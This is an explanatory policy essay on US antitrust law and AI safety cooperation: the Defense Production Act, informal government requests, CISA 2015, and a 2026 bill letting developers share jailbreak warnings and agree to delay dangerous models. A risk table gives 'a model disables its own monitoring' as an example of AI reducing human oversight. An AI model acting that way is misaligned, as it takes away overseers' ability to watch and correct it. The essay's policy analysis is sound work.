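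Section 708 is probably the best existing route for a pause among American developers. Companies have mostly used it to supply more of something, such as ships or medical equipment, but it can also cover agreements that don't raise output. The companies cannot start the process themselves, however. The Trump administration has already dismissed their request for an exemption, and its attorney general would have to find that no milder measure would work. The agreement also would not protect A and B from the European Commission.

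### When officials only ask

Officials often ask companies for help informally, but such encouragement is not a defence under antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought surplus petrol from small refiners in 1935 and 1936 to stop it from pushing down prices in the Midwest. Federal officials had earlier encouraged efforts to steady the market, and the companies said that officials knew about the purchases. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that even if officials had quietly approved, "no immunity would have thereby been obtained", because Congress had set out a formal way to get immunity and the companies had not used it. A court could reject the same defence today from AI developers that relied on a telephone call from an official instead of using section 708.

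AI companies may have received such a request in 2026. On December 3, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any later work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause, without naming sources, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. He adds that Google had told officials about similar but smaller advances. On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

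Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a request or a pause in their joint statement of December 5. They wrote that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Endorsing that view would be odd during a full pause, but the companies could have stopped for a few weeks and started again, or limited the work to a small team.

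Suppose the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause. If each decided alone to comply, they would not have made an agreement with each other, even if each knew the other had been asked. If they then promised each other not to resume first, that would be an agreement, and the NSA's request would not excuse it. An official could also create an antitrust problem by carrying assurances between them, as Toys "R" Us did between toy manufacturers. Each company should therefore keep its own record of why it stopped, and avoid making its decision depend on the other's.

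A subscriber would find it hard to show harm from a pause in this research, since few people subscribe to a chatbot to break encryption. In the joint statement, both companies also said they were strengthening safeguards to prevent their commercial models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is closer to a change in the product, and could inconvenience honest cryptographers. But the companies announced what each was doing, and did not say that either had promised the other to do it. Their right to petition the government should also protect most of their joint discussions with officials.

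VandeHei writes that the NSA sometimes slows the release of models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Secrecy makes such requests riskier for the companies, because a delay that company A cannot explain may look like part of a private agreement with company B. A dated, written request addressed only to company A would help its lawyers show that it had a separate reason for the delay, even if only a judge could read the request.

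A government request to a single company is simpler because the company can comply without making an agreement with a rival. For example, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to Just Security. The government has also asked all frontier developers for a voluntary 30-day review before they release new models. If developers A and B thought 30 days was too short and agreed to allow 90, they would be competitors agreeing to delay their releases. The government could ask each of them separately for 90 days, but A might refuse for fear that B would accept only 30.

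### Supervision and binding rules

A binding rule removes that fear, because B has to wait too. It also solves most of the antitrust problem. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court found no conspiracy in a rent cap in Berkeley, California, because the city had imposed it by law and the landlords had to obey. The landlords would have been fixing prices if they had agreed on the cap among themselves. Similarly, A and B would not be conspiring if they complied with a law that required them to hold back any model that failed a pathogen test.

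The federal government has already delayed AI models by order. In 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days because of concerns about their capabilities, Just Security reports. Anthropic could comply without a rival's consent. But export controls are poorly suited to organising a pause, because they restrict who can receive a technology, not how quickly a company can develop it.

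The president also has powers to issue orders under the Defense Production Act, and another permanent section protects companies from liability for obeying them. However, those powers mainly let the government have its own contracts filled first and direct scarce materials. A president would have to interpret them very broadly to stop a training run. The powers are also among the temporary parts of the Act, and the pending renewal bill would limit the power over contracts to declared emergencies and disasters.

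Congress could instead pass a safety law, as both Amodei and OpenAI have urged, but it had not done so by early December 2026. How much such a law would help with antitrust depends on what it required:

- If developers only had to test their models and report the results, A and B would still need an agreement to delay a dangerous one.
- If developers needed a regulator's approval before release, the regulator could delay both models without any agreement between them.
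- If the law told developers to settle the danger threshold among themselves, they would need explicit antitrust protection for those talks.

Companies would also have to keep their cooperation within the limits of the rule. If a regulator ordered an eight-week delay and companies A and B agreed to extend it to twelve weeks, the order would not protect the extra four weeks.

A state could offer another kind of protection. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed a California programme under which raisin growers held back part of their crop to raise prices, because the state had adopted and enforced the restriction. Later decisions require the state to authorise such a restriction clearly and supervise it actively. California failed the supervision requirement in 1980 because it enforced prices set by wine producers but did not review whether those prices were reasonable.

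California could therefore pass a law that let developers propose a delay to a state agency, which would decide whether to approve it and would monitor any delay it approved. That would protect the developers from federal antitrust suits, including private ones. The agency would need experts who could judge whether a model was dangerous enough to hold back. Congress could also override the law. California's SB 53 does not create such a process.

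| Route | Speed | Protection from private suits | Suitability for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Immediate once published, but the agencies have had no general guidelines since December 2024 | None, though it may influence a judge | Poor |
| Business review letter or FTC opinion | Often months; about a week in 2020 | None, though it may discourage plaintiffs | Poor, and a refusal could become evidence |
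| Section 708 agreement | About three months in 2020 | A complete defence for companies that keep to it | Good in law, but only if the administration wants one |
| Informal government request | Immediate | None for an agreement between companies | Only if each company decides alone |
| State-supervised programme | Slow, since it needs a new state law | Strong against federal antitrust claims | Possible, if the state reviews each delay |
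| Binding federal rule | Days for an order under existing powers; months or years for a new law | Strong, because obeying is not agreeing | Best, if the rule itself requires the delay |

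## A statutory exemption for AI safety cooperation

Congress could protect A and B without ordering them to do anything, by passing a statute that exempts some of their cooperation from the antitrust laws. It passed a similar exemption for cybersecurity in 2015, and the bill introduced in July 2026 copies much of that law's structure.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Under CISA 2015, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about a cyber threat, or help each other prevent or investigate one, for a cybersecurity purpose. They can share technical details, such as the address of an attacking computer, and the measures that stop the attack. They don't need to get approval or notify anyone. The exemption covers federal antitrust law and any state antitrust law consistent with it, so it protects companies from antitrust suits by customers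 and state attorneys general, which a business review letter cannot do. It does not permit price-fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

The Act also protects companies from non-antitrust lawsuits over information sharing that follows its rules, and it lets them keep trade-secret protection for information they give to the federal government.

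A and B could use the Act for some AI risks. If a criminal used A's model to break into a hospital's network, A could warn B about the method. But the Act defines a threat as something that could harm a computer system or the data on it. When someone uses a model to get instructions for making a pathogen, the danger is to people, and the computers are unharmed. A's lawyers could argue that the prompt defeats a security control, but that control protects the public, not the computer. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, which makes it hard to apply to distillation.

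### Whether the 2015 Act increased sharing

A press release on the 2026 bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), credits CISA 2015 with a decade of successful sharing. The evidence for this is thin, because nobody counts the warnings that companies exchange in private, and banks and electricity companies were already warning each other about hackers years before 2015. Just Security makes the more modest claim that the Act may have changed little about what was legal, but that it made the law far clearer.

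Better figures exist for the government's own system, which passes automated warnings between companies and agencies. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of warnings shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The exemption did not change in those years, so legal protection alone was not enough to sustain sharing through the system. Companies may still have shared many warnings directly.

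The Act lapsed for about six weeks during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. The lapse was a good chance to test whether companies shared less without the Act, but no one appears to have published a comparison. Congress has since renewed the Act for a few months at a time. A stopgap law moved the latest expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

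Infrastructure operators want the cybersecurity information-sharing law renewed for ten more years and cite AI threats as a reason for urgency, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026). Renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech, an issue unrelated to antitrust (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, Roll Call, 2026).

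Another lapse of the 2015 Act could also cause a small problem for the 2026 bill, which takes its definitions of "antitrust laws" and of the organisations it protects from that Act. Courts would probably keep using those definitions, but Congress could avoid any dispute over them by copying them into the bill.

### The six risks in the 2026 bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* protects cooperation only if it concerns at least one of six risks:

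| Risk | Example that should count | Example that is doubtful or excluded |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile nation, or an entity it owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A Chinese military laboratory distils A's model | A private Chinese company does so without state direction |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A model gives usable pathogen instructions | A model explains how to make a pipe bomb |
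| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health | An agent shuts down part of a power grid | An agent deletes a shop's website |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or switch it off | A model disables its own monitoring | A model flatters its users |
| AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above | A system builds a successor that can attack power grids | A coding tool makes engineers a little faster |
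| AI is open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of those harms or benefits a hostile nation | Russian spies could copy a model's weights | Two customers share a password |

The hostile nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The doubt about private Chinese companies matters because the sponsors mainly promote the bill as a defence against Chinese distillation. Developers can get around this doubt because the bill counts large-scale distillation as unauthorised access, and a copied model without safeguards could help someone build a weapon, whoever owns the company that copied it.

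The list excludes few frontier models. It covers the "potential" for harm, so A would not have to show that its model had ever helped anyone cause harm, and nearly every frontier model has some potential to help an attacker write malicious software. The list restricts companies' reasons for cooperating more than it restricts which models they may cooperate on.

### Exchanging information and agreeing to delay

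The bill protects two activities. Organisations acting in good faith may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without notifying anyone. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so A and B could run a joint laboratory on pathogen instructions or lend each other computing power. Small developers and universities get the same protection as large companies such as Google.

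Organisations may also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. Before they begin, they must send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval and do not have to wait for a reply.

The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and no limit on how many companies can join one. If all American developers agreed to slow their training for a year because AI was close to improving itself dangerously, they could try to rely on the bill. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) calls the exemption "narrowly tailored", which fairly describes the protection for exchanging information but not the protection for delays.

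In June, Representative Bob Latta offered a slightly weaker version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which protected exchanges of information for coordinating a delay. The July bill expressly protects the agreement to delay. This is a large improvement for A's lawyers, who worry more about the agreement than about the conversation that led to it.

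Section 3(d)(1) of the bill rules out price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. It applies only to exchanges of information and assistance, not to agreed delays. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff), lists most of this conduct as remaining illegal without mentioning the distinction. It also states that companies must notify the Department before any coordinated action, but the bill requires notice only for delays and other limits.

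The omission matters more for boycotts than for price-fixing. It would not let A and B fix prices during a delay, because raising a subscription price does not reduce a risk "via delaying or otherwise limiting" AI. But suppose they agree to refuse service to a customer they suspect of distillation for a Chinese laboratory. Section 3(d)(1) excludes this as a boycott if they treat it as assistance, but the bill may protect it if they notify the Department and call it a limit on the use of their models. The drafters may have wanted this result, since joint action against distillers is one of the bill's purposes. They could still have excluded price-fixing and market division from both activities without giving up anything useful.

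The bill does not protect trade secrets or settle who owns a joint invention. A would still depend on B's promise of confidentiality when describing its filter. The bill also lacks the 2015 Act's protection from other kinds of lawsuit, so A and B would have to check privacy law before comparing suspicious customers' payment details.

### Proving an exclusive purpose

In either activity, companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with covered risks, though the bill allows an insubstantial part of the action to serve other purposes. A and B would not lose protection just because their joint filter also pleased a few customers.

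The 2026 bill makes the exemption an affirmative defence, so if a subscriber sues, A has to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. CISA 2015 does not expressly put that burden on the company. The stricter rule is justified because A, unlike the subscriber, knows why it shared information or delayed its model.

A company that receives information must also use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. Members of the Frontier Model Forum should be able to meet this condition, because they already promise each other something similar. If B used A's warning to build a better general product, B would lose its protection. A would probably keep its own, because the condition applies only to the recipient.

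A company may have to spend a lot of money to win with an affirmative defence. A judge often cannot decide why A acted until the plaintiffs have read its messages and questioned its staff. In the invented example where A faced an expected cost of $17 million, suppose that the exemption cut A's chance of losing from 10% to 2%, but people sued just as often. The expected cost would be

0.05 × ($40 million + 3 × 0.02 × $1,000 million) = $5 million,

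which is exactly what the exchange was worth to A. A would then have a financial reason to share only if the exemption also discouraged some lawsuits. It probably would, since lawyers who work for a share of the damages avoid cases they expect to lose. Congress could discourage more of them by adding the NCRPA's rule on legal fees for frivolous claims.

### Notices and injunctions

The Justice Department would have to keep notices of delays secret, even from people who requested them under freedom-of-information law. It could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the delay. These limits would make companies more willing to describe a danger frankly. But if a subscriber sued A for damages, A would have to show that it had sent a notice, and the bill allows the notice to be used "solely" for injunctions. A judge would surely let A produce its own notice,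 but Congress should write that into the bill.

The attorney general could seek an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not block the injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the attorney general showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. For example, the government might argue that a year-long American pause would let a Chinese laboratory take the lead and use its models against the United States. A judge would have to weigh the danger from an American model against the danger from a Chinese one, and experts disagree about which is greater.

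The June amendment gave officials more power than the July bill, which lets a court decide whether companies lose protection. Under the amendment, companies would have had to notify the FTC as well, and would have lost protection if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. That would have been a stronger check on abuse, but companies could not have relied on an exemption that an official might later take away.

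### Applying the bill to a shared jailbreak

The bill fits A's shortened warning about the pathogen prompts very well. The prompts relate to a biological weapon, the warning is information, and B needs it to protect its own model. A could send the warning the same afternoon if B had the required controls.

A's original draft would be less clearly protected. It disclosed that the filter added 8% to the cost of each answer, and section 3(d)(1) excludes exchanges of cost information. It also revealed that A's next model was due in March. The 2015 Act rules out sharing future competitive plans, but the 2026 bill omits that exclusion, perhaps because a warning about an unreleased model almost always reveals something about a future product. A would still have to explain how the launch date helped B with security, and it could not do so convincingly.

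Protection would also depend on what the jailbreak does. The exemption would cover a prompt that defeats every safeguard, because it also unlocks the most dangerous answers. If a prompt only makes the model write insults, A and B would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, which would probably allow them to share it anyway.

### Applying the bill to a joint 60-day delay

Suppose A and B both plan to launch on March 1, and agree in February to wait until April 30 while they fix the flaw. They could send the Department a notice like this:

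> Both models give usable instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Neither company will release its model before April 30. Both companies will keep selling their current models and remain free to train new ones.

A and B could begin the delay as soon as they had sent the notice. Without the bill, the agreement might be illegal per se, but the bill would give them a good defence against treble damages, including under state law. They could also make the agreement more binding, because a court could enforce a lawful promise and B would risk having to compensate A if B launched early.

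The hardest part would be choosing when the delay ends. If A fixes its model in three weeks, the other 39 days would not make that model safer, and a subscriber could argue that A and B were protecting each other's sales. To answer this, A and B could let each company launch as soon as an independent tester passed its model. But then each would race to pass the test first, and the delay was meant to remove that pressure. A and B could defend a fixed date more easily if they had evidence that neither could repair its model carefully in less than 60 days.

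The agreement would also have to stay within the terms of the notice. If A and B wanted another month, they would need to send a new notice before May. If their staff discussed April's subscription prices, the bill would not protect them for doing so. Nor would the bill protect them from the European Commission, because it allows the delay but does not require it.

### Applying the bill to bias and child safety

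Suppose A and B find that their models rate job applicants with foreign names lower, or hold sexual conversations with children. Neither problem is on the list of six risks, so the bill would not protect A and B if they shared tests for either one, even though many parents would consider sexual conversations with children a more urgent problem than distillation.

That would leave A and B in their current legal position. A court would normally judge an exchange of tests under the rule of reason, and they should win. Companies have long shared digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images without needing an antitrust exemption. An agreement to delay a model until both had fixed the problem would still be much riskier.

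Lawyers could infer from the bill's list that Congress thought only the listed problems deserved protection, and become more cautious about cooperation on others. Congress could prevent this by stating in one sentence that the bill does not make any other cooperation unlawful. It could also add child safety to the list, but every addition would make the exemption easier to abuse. Bias would be a particularly difficult addition because developers compete to provide the fairness and accuracy that ordinary customers want.

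### The bill in December 2026

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate. Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, lead it in the House, where seven other members had joined them by the first day. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but this had not become law either. If the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, without passing the bill, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

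The exemption has support from people who rarely agree, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, and a staff member of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google is the only frontier developer on the sponsors' list of endorsers. Slater's endorsement is the most telling, because a former antitrust enforcer has less reason than Google to like exemptions. The Office of Senator Jim Banks quotes her as calling the exemption "well crafted" to limit the risk to competition. She ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division until February 2026, when she resigned after the White House asked her to go, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster (Correct)* (2026).

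However, the endorsers praise sharing information and defending against foreign theft. None of their published statements mentions agreements to delay models, and neither does Banks' summary of the key provisions. Congress could therefore find broad support for the information-sharing half of the bill but much less for the half that covers agreements to delay models.

### Whether an exemption is needed

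Schnabel and Crane developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, where Schnabel is president. They argue that agency guidance would help but could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Felstead also wants Congress to act, but prefers a narrow mechanism to a broad exemption.

Opponents answer that existing law already allows honest cooperation. This was the main view on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's antitrust panel in November 2026. Most respondents opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was to oppose one but support guidance. One respondent feared that Congress would write a "one-size" exemption that was neither coherent nor good for competition. At least one was open to an exemption, because explicit coordination without clear rules might gradually weaken competition.

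The panel is informal and gives only a rough idea of opinion. The Chamber also asked about slowing releases, not about sharing warnings or this bill. The respondents might well have been more supportive of an exemption for A's message about the pathogen prompts.

The two sides are partly talking about different activities. For technical warnings, the opponents are right that A would probably win in court, but A may still stay silent because winning would be expensive. For a delay, guidance cannot do much, since officials cannot make a per se violation lawful and the Supreme Court has refused to accept safety as a justification. Experts who want to allow some agreed delays therefore need a statute or a government order. Several panel members seem to doubt that such agreements are worth having at all, and that disagreement matters more than the one over guidance.

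Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also argues that once companies can cooperate without legal risk, they "lose the excuse for staying silent" (quoted by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff). If A still refused to warn B after Congress had passed the bill, people would have good reason to blame commercial rivalry. The exemption would therefore be useful even as a test of the companies' claims about antitrust.

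### A cover for cartels

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson gave the best-known objection three days after Amodei's essay. He said that if companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulations would keep new competitors out, and that adding an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". He was giving a personal opinion and noted that the president sets AI policy. The officials who dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" were also responding to what Law360 describes as a request for broad permission to slow down.

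In April, before the essay and the bill, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, Omeed Assefi, said that the US should be a giant in AI but warned companies about "information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). Under the 2026 bill, the head of the division would receive the notices.

Ferguson's objection applies only partly to the bill, which contains no new regulations that could keep competitors out. But companies could abuse its protection for delays. Suppose company A's model is two months late because a training run failed, while company B's is ready. Both models have a real flaw that engineers could fix in two weeks. A proposes a 60-day security delay, and B accepts because its current model is still selling well. A gets time to catch up, B saves the cost of an early launch, and their customers wait an extra 46 days for no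 security benefit.

Just Security replies that the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. A and B would have trouble proving an exclusive purpose if a judge saw an email about the failed training run. But they would have to prove it only if someone sued, and most people would never learn of the agreement. The Department would have their notice, but the bill does not require officials to investigate it or even reply. Regulators took years to act against the American and the European carmakers they accused of using such cooperation to hold back a solution.

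Exchanges of technical information are harder to turn into a cartel. A and B could exaggerate a danger in their messages, but they would not profit from doing so unless they also agreed to withhold something.

### Smaller companies

Large developers could also use cooperation to exclude small ones. Under the bill, A and B may share warnings with each other and leave out a startup whose model has the same flaw. They could also agree to stop releasing open-weight models, which might improve security but would hurt small companies that build products on those models and compete with A and B.

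Supporters reply that small developers suffer most from the current uncertainty because they have fewer lawyers. Just Security also points out that the bill would protect any small developer that joined an exchange, though a legal right to take part is of little use to startups that aren't invited.

Congress could require any exchange that relies on the exemption to admit developers that meet published security standards, and to send urgent warnings to affected developers that have not joined. A warning could tell a startup that its model should have a particular filter without including the pathogen prompts. Congress should not require A to share everything with everyone, since a malicious group could set up a company to receive the prompts.

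### Secrecy

Under the bill, A and B could hold back a model for a year without telling the public about their agreement. Customers might assume that technical difficulties had caused the delay, and investors might misjudge both companies. A subscriber who suspected an agreement could sue, but would need enough evidence to survive a motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could quote an essay and several public replies, but this subscriber might have no similar statements to cite.

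There are good reasons for some secrecy. If the Department published a notice that two unreleased models could help make a pathogen, thieves would know which models to steal. A detailed notice might also reveal the flaw. But these reasons apply mainly to the technical details and become much weaker once the companies have fixed the models. The government could publish the companies' names and a general description, as it does for a joint venture's filing under the NCRPA, waiting until the delay had ended if necessary.

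Secrecy also makes the exemption less useful to honest companies. If A can publicly explain that it has agreed to a limited delay for a specific reason, people have less reason to suspect a wider conspiracy. The bill restricts what the Department can do with the notice, but it does not stop A and B from announcing the delay themselves.

### Regulation instead of an exemption

Some critics think Congress should regulate developers and leave antitrust law unchanged. One member of the Chamber's panel argued that the major developers have shown they lack the right incentives, so the government should set the rules before anything goes wrong. Hanley and Rao, who dismissed the companies' request as a ruse, also propose a way to organise safety talks until the federal government leads.

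Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf compares outside evaluators at AI companies with government supervisors at banks. The supervisors can do their job because the law puts them there and backs them with large fines. Evaluators invited by a company may depend on it for money and hope to work there later. This objection also applies to the 2026 bill, which allows A and B to cooperate but cannot make them do it well, or at all. A developer that wanted to release a dangerous model could refuse to join the delay.

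Lawmakers are already considering regulation. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk assessments and hire licensed auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also renew CISA 2015. The draft immediately met opposition, partly because it would override state AI laws. Two of the six representatives who introduced it, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also cosponsor the 2026 collaboration bill, so they evidently see regulation and an exemption as compatible.

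A statutory exemption and regulation can work together. A regulator can force an unwilling developer to test a model, but a developer's engineers may discover a new danger months before the regulator has written a rule about it. An exemption for warnings between developers would help during those months. The argument for protecting agreed delays is weaker if Congress can pass a law that lets a regulator order them, since an order would bind every developer and would not depend on the companies' motives. However, Congress has been trying to agree on AI regulation for years, and developers may build the next dangerous model before it does.

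### Other ways to design the exemption

Congress could add several safeguards to the bill, most of which it has used in other laws:

| Safeguard | What it would achieve | What it would cost | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Officials could stop a false security delay before it began | Time, and more political control over the companies | Section 708 of the Defense Production Act |
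| A waiting period after notice | Officials could object without having to approve every plan | Too slow for an emergency | The Shipping Act of 1984 |
| An expiry date | Congress would have to check whether the exemption worked | Uncertainty whenever the date came near | CISA 2015 |
| Public reporting | Customers, rivals and researchers could look for abuse | Some risk of exposing flaws or business plans | The NCRPA |
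| Seats for outsiders | Someone without a product to sell would hear the discussion | More leaks, and slower meetings | Section 708, under which an official chairs the meetings |

Prior approval would be the strongest protection against a cartel, but it would give the Justice Department's leaders a lot of power. An administration that opposed any slowdown could refuse every request, and one that favoured a particular company could approve delays that helped that company. The Department would also need technical advice to judge whether a model was dangerous. For urgent cases, Congress could let A and B start a delay immediately but require them to end it after 14 days unless the Department had approved the rest.

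The Shipping Act offers a compromise. Shipping lines file their agreements with a federal commission and usually have to wait 45 days. They can then go ahead unless the commission gets a court order blocking them. A one-week waiting period might work for agreements between AI developers, since the antitrust agencies reviewed pandemic projects in about that time.

An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider a law it had written in a hurry. Without one, an exemption can last for decades. Congress exempted much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law in 1945 and did not remove the exemption for health insurers until 2021. But Congress may not renew a law on time. Companies temporarily lost their protection under CISA 2015 because of disputes unrelated to whether it worked. Congress could protect the exchange of warnings for ten years and agreed delays for only three. It could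 also limit each delay to 90 days and require new evidence for an extension.

Outsiders would be most useful if they had a specific job. An independent evaluator could confirm that a model had failed a dangerous-capability evaluation, and later that its developer had fixed the problem. Both findings would help honest companies prove their purpose and make it harder for A to disguise a failed training run as a security delay. An observer who only attended the meetings might not understand the technical discussion and could easily miss an agreement that A and B reached somewhere else.

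Congress could also split the bill. It could quickly pass the protection for exchanging information and assistance, which has wide support and a fairly low risk of abuse, and spend longer on the protection for delays. Felstead's suggested amendment to the NCRPA, which would cover only pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review, would be a good starting point for the second law. But Congress might never return to the subject. A and B would then have no safe way to agree to wait until both had fixed a dangerous flaw, even though they could safely tell each other about it.
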